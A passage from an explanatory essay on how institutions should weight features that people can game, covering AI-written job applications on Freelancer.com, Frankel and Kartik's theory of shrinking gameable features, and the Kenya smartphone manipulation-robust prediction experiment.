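An input can also lose its value without anyone removing it, if it becomes very easy to fake. Job applications lost value this way once applicants could write them with language models. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications.

The study looked at Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short-term jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. Employers have little time to judge applicants. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. The data covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

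Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal was written and how closely it responded to the job post. They counted the customised parts double and gave no credit for customisation to proposals copied almost unchanged from another application. They also estimated each worker's effort from the time between opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Workers who spent more time on an application wrote more customised proposals, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers therefore had good reason to consider the proposals, even though most workers wrote them in less than two minutes.

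By 2024, the same difference in score was worth only about $15, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, higher scores were associated with less effort.

These comparisons do not show whether employers hired worse workers as a result, because language models could have changed the market in other ways too. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. In their model, able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, so they write better ones on average, and employers treat a good proposal as a sign of ability. They used workers' bids and effort to infer each worker's ability and the lowest price the worker would accept. They then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers saw only bids and details such as a worker's reputation and country.

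In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they did worse when employers relied more on price. Average wages fell by 5%.

The simulation goes further than the observed change, since employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. It also measures only the ability that workers reveal through their proposals. Employers separately valued a good reputation, and the model cannot show how much of that preference reflects other kinds of ability.

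Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied how employers on the same website responded after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Workers whose earlier letters were less tailored gained the most from the tool, which made good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers turned to workers' track records instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they followed the market for only about five months after the launch and call this result preliminary.

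Interviewed by empiricrafting in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill says that AI can blur or sharpen the differences between applicants, depending on the conditions. The gap between the most able applicants' letters and everyone else's may widen if those applicants also benefit most from AI. The evidence on cover letters mostly suggests the opposite. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models helped weaker applicants most and that letters became less informative.

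### What the remaining inputs could replace

The remaining inputs could replace much more of the lost information in Medicare than on Freelancer.com. CMS still had 115 condition groups after its revision, many of which described the same patients as the diagnoses it removed. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the other characteristics of Freelancer.com workers visible to employers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Proposals had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation.

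Despite the large loss of information, employers' overall benefit in the simulation rose by slightly under 1%, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers. Workers as a group lost 4%, even after counting the effort they saved by not writing proposals, and the most able lost the most work. Medicare, by contrast, had been overpaying because of the inputs it removed, so it could save money even if its predictions became somewhat worse for patients with the removed conditions.

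Reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, but workers need previous jobs on the website to build a reputation. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift towards track records may favour established workers over newcomers, for whom a good letter had been one of the few ways to stand out.

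## How much weight a gameable feature should keep

For the diagnoses it removed, CMS went from full weight to none. A designer can also choose a weight in between, and Frankel and Kartik work out how large it should be if the designer's only aim is accuracy. The q in the running example is what they call a person's natural action, the value x would take if the score did not depend on x.

The constant k in that example is larger when people gain more from a better decision, when the feature is easier to change, and when people differ more in their ability to game it. It is smaller when the real differences between people are larger, because the same amount of gaming then hides less of them.

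### Information loss and misallocation loss

If gaming inflates every applicant's score by the same amount, the lender can correct for it by lowering the intercept, the constant it adds to every score. Therefore, only differences in applicants' ability to game the feature do lasting harm to accuracy.

Frankel and Kartik split the designer's error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain under the best linear prediction rule for the data people now produce. Misallocation loss is the additional error from using a different rule.

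If a lender has only x and k = 1, then under the naive weight of 1, x equals q + g and half of its variance comes from gaming. The best linear prediction of q would put a weight of 0.5 on x and have an error of 0.5, which is the information loss. The lender's weight of 1 is twice that, which adds a misallocation loss of 0.5 and brings the total error to 1. A lender that ignores x also has an error of 1, but all of it is misallocation loss, because nobody games x and the lender could predict q perfectly from the ungamed values.

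More generally, when the lender uses a weight of b,

best weight for the resulting data = 1 / (1 + k²b²)

information loss = k²b² / (1 + k²b²)

A higher weight therefore always makes the data less informative.

### Why the best weight is below the one retraining finds

A lender whose errors suddenly rise will probably refit its model to recent data. In the example with only x, the first refit lowers the weight from 1 to 0.5. Applicants then game half as much, x becomes more informative, and the next refit raises the weight to 0.8. The next two refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the swings narrow until the weight settles at about 0.68. At this fixed point, the weight is the best one for the data it produces, and misallocation loss is zero.

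*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares fixed points to echo chambers, because the data a designer collects at a fixed point never contradict the model. A better model may exist, but finding it requires knowing how people would respond to models the designer has not yet used.

The committed optimum is the weight that gives the lowest error after people have responded, if the designer announces it and keeps to it. Frankel and Kartik prove that this weight is always below the fixed point but above zero. Misallocation loss is at its minimum at the fixed point, so lowering the weight slightly from there barely raises it, while information loss falls steadily.

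In the example, cutting the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces information loss by about 0.0064 and adds 0.0004 of misallocation loss. Doubling the cut doubles the reduction in information loss but roughly quadruples the added misallocation loss. Further cuts are worthwhile until the weight reaches 0.59, where the next cut would add as much loss as it removes.

| Weight on x | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total error |
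|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x ignored) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (committed optimum) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Once the lender uses 0.59, a regression on the new data would give x a weight of 0.74, which is higher than the fixed point. Applicants are gaming less, so x is more informative than a weight of 0.59 would suggest. An analyst who sees only these data would advise raising the weight, but the lender has to keep it at 0.59.

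Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, explains the difference another way. A lender that refits its model takes the noise in x as given and ignores its own part in causing it. Retraining therefore settles on the weight the lender would choose if it minimised its error but counted only half of the gaming term, k²b⁴.

Frankel and Kartik find that if gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action, the optimal weight under commitment is at most about 21% below the fixed-point weight, however gameable the feature is.

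### The running example with both features

The lender in the running example also has z, the repayment record that nobody can fake. For any weight b on x, the best weight on z is (1 − b)/2. Substituting this into the error formula gives

error = (1 − b)²/2 + k²b⁴

which is lowest where 4k²b³ = 1 − b. With k = 1, the solution is b = 0.5 and w = 0.25, and the error is 0.1875. Retraining settles at b = 0.59 and w = 0.205, with an error of 0.205. (The 0.59 matches the committed optimum for the lender with only x purely because of the numbers chosen.)

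| k | Naive model | Removal | Fixed point | Best hardened model | Best b | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.314 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

At k = 1, keeping x at its best weight cuts the error by more than 60% compared with removing it. The fixed point provides about 94% of that improvement, so commitment adds little here. Most of the benefit comes from giving x a moderate weight instead of its full weight or none.

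However, retraining reaches the fixed point only if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, which in this example means that k must be below about 1.4. At k = 3, the weight on x ends up alternating between about 0.06 and 0.94, and the error is about 7 whenever the weight is high.

As k rises, the error of the best hardened model approaches but never reaches 0.5, the error from removing the feature. This is because the benefit of a small weight b grows in proportion to b, while the harm from gaming grows with b⁴. At k = 10, a weight of 0.01 on x lowers the error by 0.01 through the extra signal, and gaming adds back only 0.000001. At a weight of 0.1, the signal lowers the error by 0.095 and gaming raises it by 0.01. At 0.2 the two effects are nearly equal, at 0.18 and 0.16, and at 0.3 gaming raises the error by 0.81, over three times as much as the signal lowers it.

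These are the best linear models. Frankel and Kartik say nonlinear rules can typically do better, but linear ones are easier to verify and commit to.

The lender also needs a reasonable estimate of k. If it chose b = 0.5 and w = 0.25 because it believed k was 1, but k was really above 2.45, it would do worse than if it had removed the feature. A designer without a good estimate can shrink all the weights instead. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) finds that ridge regression can partly cancel the loss that people's responses cause, especially when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and people respond to a similar degree on each.

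### If gaming does not shrink with the weight

The case for a small weight depends on people gaming less when the weight is lower. They might not, for instance if they know that a feature counts but not how much. If applicants inflate x by k·g whatever its weight, then at k = 10 the best weight on x is only 0.005 and the error is 0.4975. Keeping x is still better in principle than removing it, but the gain is too small to justify collecting the data.

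Gaming can also be all or nothing, a case Frankel and Kartik analyse in an appendix. As an invented example, suppose half of all applicants would repay, and these already hold a certificate. The others will get one only if it raises their score, which runs from 0 to 1, by at least 0.3.

- A naive lender gives a score of 1 to applicants with the certificate and 0 to those without. Everyone gets one, and the average squared error is 0.5.
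- A lender that retrains finds that half of certificate holders repay, so it gives them a score of 0.5. Since having no certificate still means a score of 0, everyone continues to get one, and the error is 0.25.
- A lender that commits gives 0.65 to applicants with the certificate and 0.35 to those without. The difference of 0.3 is no more than the certificate costs, so applicants who would not repay have no reason to get one. The error falls to about 0.12.

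The certificate separates good applicants from bad ones perfectly once the reward for having it is small enough, but it would look worthless in the lender's records at the fixed point, where everyone has it. Reducing the reward from 0.5 to 0.31 would achieve nothing, because everyone would still get the certificate. Frankel and Kartik attribute this to their assumption that gaming costs the same for everybody. If costs varied, some people would stop gaming with each reduction, and the benefit would be more gradual.

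This example also shows that when everyone can game a feature equally well, the gaming is harmless only if the feature has room to rise. If people who would not repay can reach the same maximum as everyone else, the lender cannot separate the two groups by changing the intercept. An exam has the same problem if many candidates get full marks.

Yes-or-no decisions cause a different kind of jump. An applicant gains nothing by moving part of the way to a cut-off, so in the standard theory people either move exactly to it or do not move at all. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that if even a small share of people never game, no fixed point exists, meaning that the lender always wants to change its rule after applicants respond to it. If the applicants just below the cut-off who do not game are good risks, the lender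 should lower the cut-off to admit them. If they are bad risks, so are the applicants who started in the same range and gamed their way up to the cut-off, and the lender should raise it slightly to exclude them.

People usually respond less abruptly than the theory assumes. If they responded as it assumes, the data would show a gap below each cut-off and a spike at it. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which show neither, even though lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did spike at the pass marks, but teachers caused the spikes by adjusting marks, and they disappeared after the state reformed grading. When Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that people aim at the cut-off imprecisely, fixed points exist again. This evidence makes gradual responses plausible, but it does not show that gaming falls in proportion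 to a feature's weight. That assumption fits interest rates and credit limits, which change gradually with a score, better than it fits a single pass mark.

### Commitment when lenders compete

A designer can benefit from commitment only if people respond to that designer's own rule. Websites tailor their pages to Google in particular, so Google could reduce gaming by giving less weight to page elements that are easy to manipulate. A small bank has no comparable influence, because its borrowers manage their credit records with many lenders in mind.

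Suppose many identical lenders use the best hardened model at k = 1, so each has an error of 0.1875. One of them refits its model to the resulting data, which gives b = 0.67 and w = 0.17. Borrowers hardly notice the change, so they game no more, and that lender's error falls to 0.167. But every other lender has the same incentive to refit. Once they have all refitted until none wants to change, they reach the fixed point, where each has an error of 0.205.

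*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proves a more general version of this result. When identical firms share a population equally, the market approaches the fixed point as the number of firms grows, but firms that collude choose the committed optimum. The paper also shows that the most a firm can gain by anticipating people's responses depends on how much it can change their behaviour, so a firm with little such power loses almost nothing by fitting its model in the ordinary way.

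Frankel and Kartik similarly conclude that the more colleges compete, the more fully each will use test scores, and the less accurate admissions may become. They suggest that government intervention could improve accuracy in such markets. But their model leaves out prices and choice, so it is not a general argument for letting lenders coordinate.

### Several features and a single score

Ball studies a partial form of commitment, in which an agency combines several features into a score and lenders see only the score. His main example is FICO, which he says has 90% of the American credit-scoring market. A lender that saw the separate features would refit its own model and give the gameable ones more weight, but it cannot do this with only the score.

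Lenders can still rescale the total. If an agency lowered every weight to discourage gaming, lenders would learn that a one-point difference in score meant more than one point of creditworthiness, and would stretch the scores to match. The agency therefore has to keep its scores correct on average. The best score gives some features less weight than a regression on the same data would, and others more. If there is only one feature, the agency cannot do better than showing it to lenders directly, because they can undo any change in its weight.

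In Ball's two-feature example, each feature is the sum of quality and independent noise, both with a variance of 1. If gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1 for feature A and 2 for feature B, Ball's equations give these results.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Fixed point | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Agency's score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
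| Full commitment | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Every rule that accounts for gaming moves weight away from B, the feature on which people's gaming abilities differ more, but none drops B entirely. Ball proves that all the weights stay positive whenever the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others. If the noise is correlated, a feature can have a negative weight because it helps cancel the errors in another.

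In this example, the agency's score brings a tiny improvement, and full commitment adds another tiny one. As in the running example, retraining achieves most of what is possible, provided it settles.

Ball also finds that the more informative a feature is about quality, the further its weight should be below the regression weight. This is because an informative feature has a high weight to begin with, so it attracts more gaming. Its weight should still be higher than that of a less informative feature that is equally gameable.

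Hiding the weights could help or harm accuracy in this kind of model. If it reduced everyone's reason to game by the same amount, the features would become more informative. But people might form different beliefs about the weights, and those who guessed correctly would gain more from gaming than the rest. Ball leaves open which effect is larger.

### When gaming ability is informative

So far, we have assumed that gaming ability is unrelated to what the designer wants to predict. If better applicants are also better at gaming, gaming tends to raise the scores that should be high, which reduces the lowest error the designer can achieve. Frankel and Kartik suggest that test preparation may work this way, because students from richer families tend to have both better schooling and more coaching.

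Fake reviews may show the opposite pattern, since unscrupulous sellers may also sell worse products. Gaming then narrows the visible gap between good and bad sellers, and a platform may need to weight reviews heavily to restore it. If k is small and the negative correlation is strong enough, the best weight is even higher than the naive one, though still below the fixed point. Commitment can also matter far more here than in the earlier examples. With an almost perfect negative correlation and k just above 0.25, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the feature, while the committed optimum is almost perfectly accurate.

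A designer may also want to predict gaming ability itself, since a student who is good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses for the same reason. Frankel and Kartik consider a designer who wants to predict a weighted average of the natural action and gaming ability, when the two are uncorrelated. Putting more weight on the feature makes it less informative about the natural action but more informative about gaming ability. If gaming ability's share of the average is above a threshold, the best weight is above the fixed point. The threshold is about 38% when the constant that scales everyone's gaming is 1, and it is higher for features that are easier to manipulate.

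The best weight changes again if the designer cares about more than accuracy. A government that wants citizens to spend less time and money gaming an eligibility rule should choose a lower weight than accuracy alone would justify. A school that wants its students to study harder may prefer a higher one. Retraining does not adjust for either aim, because it only fits the model to data people have already produced.

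## Training a model on predicted manipulation: the Kenya smartphone experiment

The best weight in the running example depends on k, which the lender has to estimate. A lender with a thousand phone features would need an estimate for each. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (forthcoming in the American Economic Review), Björkegren and colleagues estimated k for phone features by experiment, then tested the resulting models on smartphone owners in Kenya.

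### How the method works

As in the running example, each further unit of change takes a person more effort than the last. The method assumes that moving a feature by an amount d costs ½·c·d², so a person who faces a weight of β on the feature moves it by β/c. With several features, β is a list of weights and C is a matrix of costs. Someone whose natural behaviour is x then moves to

x + C⁻¹β

Someone with twice the average gaming ability has half the costs, and so moves every feature twice as far.

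1. The designer records how people behave when nothing depends on their behaviour.
2. The designer then pays people to change a single behaviour, choosing both the behaviour and the rate of pay at random.
3. The average response gives the cost of each behaviour. If 1 cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts a week, c is 1/29, or about 0.035.
4. How far each person moves, compared with the average response, gives the spread in gaming ability.
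5. The designer chooses the intercept α and the weights β that minimise the average of (y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))², where y is the outcome. The average covers many random draws of gaming ability, because the designer will not know the ability of a new applicant.

Ordinary regression treats the features as fixed, whereas step 5 compares rules by the behaviour each would cause.

A lender already using its rule has no record of how people behave when they aren't gaming it. It can still use the method if it varies the rule's weights at random, because it can then estimate the gaming and subtract it, but the result depends more on the assumed form of the costs of gaming. The method does not require repeated observations of each person. When Björkegren and colleagues kept only one paid week per participant, the cost estimates hardly changed.

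### A simulated disaster

The paper includes a simulation with settings that make gaming very harmful. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first of three features, which is also the easiest to fake. A random half of the people can game the features ten times as easily as the rest.

| Rule | Weights on the three features | Squared error on training data | Squared error when deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
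| Ordinary regression | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| First retraining | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Second retraining | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Under the ordinary regression, gaming raises the scores of the less able half by about 9 points and those of the more able half by about 90. Subtracting the average rise of 50 would still leave an error of around 1,670, because the two halves' scores rise by such different amounts. Under the strategy-robust rule, the rises are only about 0.2 and 2.1 points. That rule avoids the large error but recovers only part of the signal. For comparison, giving everyone the average score would have an error of about 10.

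The first retraining nearly removes the first feature. The regression puts large weights on the other two to replace the lost signal, and people game those instead. Because nobody now fakes the first feature, it looks reliable in the new data, and the second retraining restores its weight. The cycle never settles, and after a thousand rounds the error is still above 1,000, even though each new rule looks accurate on the data used to fit it.

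Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, dampens the swings. The error falls to 8.55 by the third retraining and eventually settles at 7.19, only slightly above the strategy-robust rule's error. But by then the designer has used the rules with errors of 4,198 and 1,491.

### Why LASSO can drop the wrong feature

Designers often simplify a model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights. The penalty shrinks the weights and drops features by setting weak weights to exactly zero, which might seem to offer some protection against gaming.

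Björkegren and colleagues simulated two unrelated features with true weights of 1.4 and 1, where the second is eight times as hard to fake. LASSO takes the same amount off both weights as the penalty rises, so the second reaches zero while the first is still at 0.4. The resulting model is simpler but relies entirely on the feature that is easier to fake. This happens because LASSO does not account for how hard each feature is to fake and keeps whichever predicts best on clean data. The strategy-robust method instead moves weight towards the second feature as gaming becomes easier.

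### Paying people to change their phone habits

The experiment ran in Nairobi from 2019 to January 2020, with 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how they used their phones, including calls, texts, battery levels and the apps they opened. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them, such as whether they had a high income. Average weekly payments were close to the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, about $5.

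Each week the app offered a new challenge. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which gave the clean data. In others they earned money for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent in the evening. The table gives some of the resulting estimates, with the last column calculated from the formula.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Predicted weekly increase at 1 cent each |
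|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

Texts were by far the easiest to fake. More complex features, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were generally harder to change than simple counts. Individual estimates can be imprecise. For example, the estimated effect of paying 1 cent per text in a direct regression was about 25 extra texts, with a standard error of 16.

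The payments also provide evidence on whether people game a feature less when its weight is smaller, as the case for a small weight assumes. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the rate of pay, though people responded less to penalties than to rewards. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most in how far different people changed them. Those differences harm accuracy, so easily changed features do damage both because people change them more and because the changes vary more between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

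### Results of the live test

In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them either a naive rule fitted with LASSO or a strategy-robust one. They also randomly chose which participants would see the formula in plain language and get a calculator for trying out different behaviours.

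The naive rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents, and replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.12 cents for each evening text. By the formula, texts accounted for over 80% of how much gaming would raise the naive score. The new weights cut the total rise by more than three-quarters, although the rule still used texts sent, the easiest feature to fake.

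The table shows the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

| | Naive rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | $3.66 | $3.73 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the strategy-robust version's error was 11% lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). This is a reduction of about 21% in squared error, the measure used in the running example. When the rule was hidden, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

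Disclosure raised the naive rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). If the designer also switched to the strategy-robust rule, the error was only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed naive rule (standard error 4.2 percentage points). The 23% figure comes from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). Björkegren and colleagues revised it to 17% in the 2023 version of the paper.

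The evidence that disclosure increases error is weaker than the evidence for the strategy-robust rule's advantage. Some participants had earlier earned money for changing a behaviour that the final rule used, so they had in effect practised. Among those who had not, the strategy-robust rule still did better when disclosed, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68 for the naive rule. But in this group the naive rule had a higher error when hidden, at $5.12, than when disclosed. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45, but it provides no evidence that disclosure increased the error.

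### How far the results carry over

The researchers selected characteristics for which the naive and strategy-robust rules differed enough to compare, a criterion not in their registered plan, so the average gain would probably be smaller for characteristics chosen at random. For income alone, the strategy-robust rule had an error of $3.48 when disclosed, compared with $3.68 for the naive rule, but each group had fewer than 100 observations and the difference was not significant (p = 0.495). Every rule used at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small screen, whereas a lender's model might use hundreds.

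The phone data also predicted income and intelligence poorly, explaining about 3% of the variation (R² near 0.03). Even perfect protection against gaming would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 1.5% compared with paying everyone the same amount. Phone data can be more useful in lending, as Björkegren and Grissen found for loan defaults in South America, and hardening would then protect a more valuable signal.

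The model using the estimated costs was better at ranking rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an average error of $7.81 for the disclosed naive rules, when the actual error was $4.64, but came within about 10 cents for the strategy-robust rules. When it left out differences in gaming ability, it ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as a model that assumed nobody would respond.

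### Removing the easiest features to fake

Björkegren and colleagues compared their method with removal only in simulation. No participant faced a rule from which they had removed the gameable features.

The researchers ranked behaviours by how hard they were to manipulate, then fitted LASSO to the hardest half and again to the hardest quarter. They used their estimates of this difficulty to predict how people would respond to each rule. They classed people as intelligent if they scored above the median on a non-verbal reasoning test.

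| Rule | Income, no gaming | Income, after gaming | Intelligence, no gaming | Intelligence, after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, all features | $3.572 | $3.876 | $4.972 | $4.988 |
| Cheapest half removed | $3.602 | $3.602 | $4.991 | $4.991 |
| Cheapest three-quarters removed | $3.615 | $3.615 | $4.999 | $4.999 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.584 | $3.591 | $4.973 | $4.975 |

The errors are the same in both columns, so removal stopped the gaming. For income, removing the half of the features that were easiest to game achieved about 96% of the strategy-robust rule's improvement over the naive rule. For intelligence, removal did worse than the naive rule, because gaming added less than 2 cents to the naive rule's error and the lost signal added more.

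A cut-off based only on how hard a feature is to manipulate ignores how useful the feature is. The number of calls made was in the easier half, so both removal rules dropped it, even though people with higher incomes made noticeably more calls. The strategy-robust rule kept the feature at about 80% of its naive weight.

The features left after removal may be too weak for LASSO to use. LASSO keeps a feature only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, and if it keeps none, everyone gets the same payment. The intelligence rule built from the quarter of features costliest to manipulate was at best marginally better than a uniform payment. Its error was $4.999, while paying everyone $5 would have given an error of exactly $5.00, because the correct payment was always either $0 or $10.

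Part of this result comes from the researchers' decision to keep the LASSO penalty at the level that selected three features from the full set. A designer left with weaker features would normally try a lighter penalty, which might have kept more of the signal. On the other hand, the simulated designer knew from measurements how easy each feature was to fake, which most designers have to guess.

The strategy-robust rule's advantage over removing the half of the features that were easiest to manipulate was 1.1 cents for income and 1.6 cents for intelligence, on payments of up to $10. Even this small advantage depends on people responding as the cost model predicts, and the strategy-robust rule was fitted to that same model. The comparison supports keeping some gameable features in principle, but it is weak evidence that a real designer would gain much by doing so.

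In a similar simulation of retraining, the retrained rules were nearly as accurate as the strategy-robust ones after about four rounds, but further retraining made them less accurate. The income rule got only slightly worse, while the intelligence rule ended up less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

### Guessing the costs instead of measuring them

Paying hundreds of people to change their habits is expensive, so the researchers also asked others to predict the changes. They surveyed 158 online workers and 13 experts in fields such as economics and machine learning. In a typical question, they gave the number of texts a person usually sent in a week and asked how many that person would send if paid 2 cents for each.

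The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. Respondents correctly thought that calls were harder to fake than texts, but they guessed that the cost of making a call was 1.4 times that of sending a text, when the measured cost was about 14 times as high. They also expected texts received to be much harder to fake than texts sent, but the measured costs were almost the same.

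Even so, the guesses helped in predicting income. In simulation, a strategy-robust rule trained on them had an error of $3.644 after gaming, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement that measured costs brought. The guesses made no real difference for intelligence. Rough estimates can help because a designer mainly needs to avoid large weights on features that are very easy to fake. But removing the half of the features that were cheapest to fake gave a lower error for income, $3.602, so a designer who can identify those features without knowing their exact costs may do as well by dropping them.

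### Secrecy as a rival defence

In the live experiment, the naive rule was the most accurate when it was kept hidden. Its error was $3.78, compared with $4.13 for the disclosed strategy-robust rule, apparently because people were bad at guessing what the app rewarded. When people could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that raised their payment, compared with 39% when they could not. People asked to look like high earners without seeing the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts on average. Both changes would have lowered their payment, though neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

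The experiment's conditions favoured secrecy, however. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing a disclosed one for the same characteristic. Real borrowers have longer to experiment and can share what they learn. The researchers cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rules over several months, then took $30,000 in one day. Legal demands for explanation also make secrecy difficult. The European Union's data protection rules, for example, require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

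A designer who wants to keep a rule secret can still make it strategy-robust. In the experiment, doing so did not measurably increase the error while the rule was hidden. If the rule leaked, the error would rise to about $4.13, instead of $4.64 for a rule that was not strategy-robust.

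## Choosing which features to drop and how far to shrink the rest

The strategy-robust rules in the Kenya experiment gave each feature its own weight. Kaur and colleagues examine how well an institution can do if it can only drop features and apply one common level of shrinkage to the remaining weights.

Ridge regression shrinks the weights by minimising the squared error on clean data plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. The institution has to choose λ and S, the set of features to keep.

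### How gaming enters the model

As in the Kenya method, manipulation costs are quadratic. An organisation that faces the weights θ therefore moves its features by Kθ, where K is the inverse of the cost matrix, and this raises its score by θ′Kθ. The error after gaming is

error = (θ − θ\*)′ Σ (θ − θ\*) + (a + θ′Kθ)² + σ²

Here θ\* is the vector of best weights on clean data, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, a is any change the designer makes to the intercept, and σ² is the error no linear model can eliminate.

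In this model all organisations game equally well, so everyone's score rises by the same amount. Kaur and colleagues prove that a designer who knew K could lower the intercept by that amount, keep every feature at full weight and lose nothing. Dropping and shrinking features help only because Kaur and colleagues assume that the institution fits its model to clean data in the usual way and leaves the intercept alone.

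That assumption fits Medicare poorly, because CMS already makes a flat cut and insurers differ widely in how intensely they code.

But the same formula covers differences between organisations. Suppose each one has a gaming ability that scales how far it moves every feature, and the designer has already subtracted the average inflation. If the remaining differences in ability have a variance of 1, they add (θ′Kθ)² to the error, and changing the intercept cannot remove this term. The running example fits this case, with K containing k for x and 0 for z, so the results on dropping and shrinking apply to it too.

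### The three terms of the bound

Kaur and colleagues compare each retained set with a benchmark, the lowest error a designer could reach by setting every weight separately without changing the intercept. They prove that with the best λ, the error exceeds the benchmark by at most

−[Γ(all) − Γ(S)] + L(S) + C(S)·δ(S)²

The part in square brackets is the relief from gaming. Γ(S) is the loss that gaming causes when the designer uses only the features in S but sets each weight as well as possible:

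Γ(S) = min over η of (η − θ_S)′ Σ_SS (η − θ_S) + (η′ K_SS η)²

The weights refitted on clean data are θ_S, and the weights the designer uses instead are η. Using η lowers accuracy somewhat but reduces gaming. Γ(S) is the lowest possible sum of the accuracy loss and the loss from gaming. Dropping very gameable features usually reduces Γ(S).

L(S) is the predictive loss, the signal in the dropped features that the retained ones cannot recover.

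The last term, C(S)·δ(S)², is a penalty for mismatched manipulation costs. A designer with a free choice of weights would shrink the easily gamed features most. Ridge regression has only one λ, so it shrinks some features too little and others too much. The mismatch is

δ(S) = min over γ ≥ 0 of ‖Σ_SS^(−1/2) (K_SS − γI) Σ_SS^(−1/2)‖

The matrix γI represents the case where all features are equally gameable, and the double bars measure the largest discrepancy between that case and the real one. If the features are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, and some have a gameability of 5 while the rest have 1, δ is half the difference between 5 and 1, which is 2. If S contains features from only one of the two groups, δ is zero. The multiplier C(S) grows with the strength of the signal and the amount of gaming.

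The relief from gaming that comes from removing a feature can never exceed the predictive loss, because a designer who can set each weight separately could already set that feature's weight to zero. Removal can therefore bring the institution closer to the benchmark only by reducing the mismatch.

The bound can be very loose. In the running example with k = 1, the mismatch penalty for keeping both features is about 89, while the actual loss from using a single level of shrinkage is 0.006. The bound is more useful for showing which properties of a feature set matter than for choosing between sets.

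### One shrinkage level in the running example

Ridge regression on clean data gives the running example these weights:

b = (1 + λ) / (λ² + 3λ + 1)

w = λ / (λ² + 3λ + 1)

The table compares the error at the best λ with the errors from removing x and from setting both weights freely.

| k | x removed | Both kept, one shrinkage level | Both kept, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
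| 3 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.314 |
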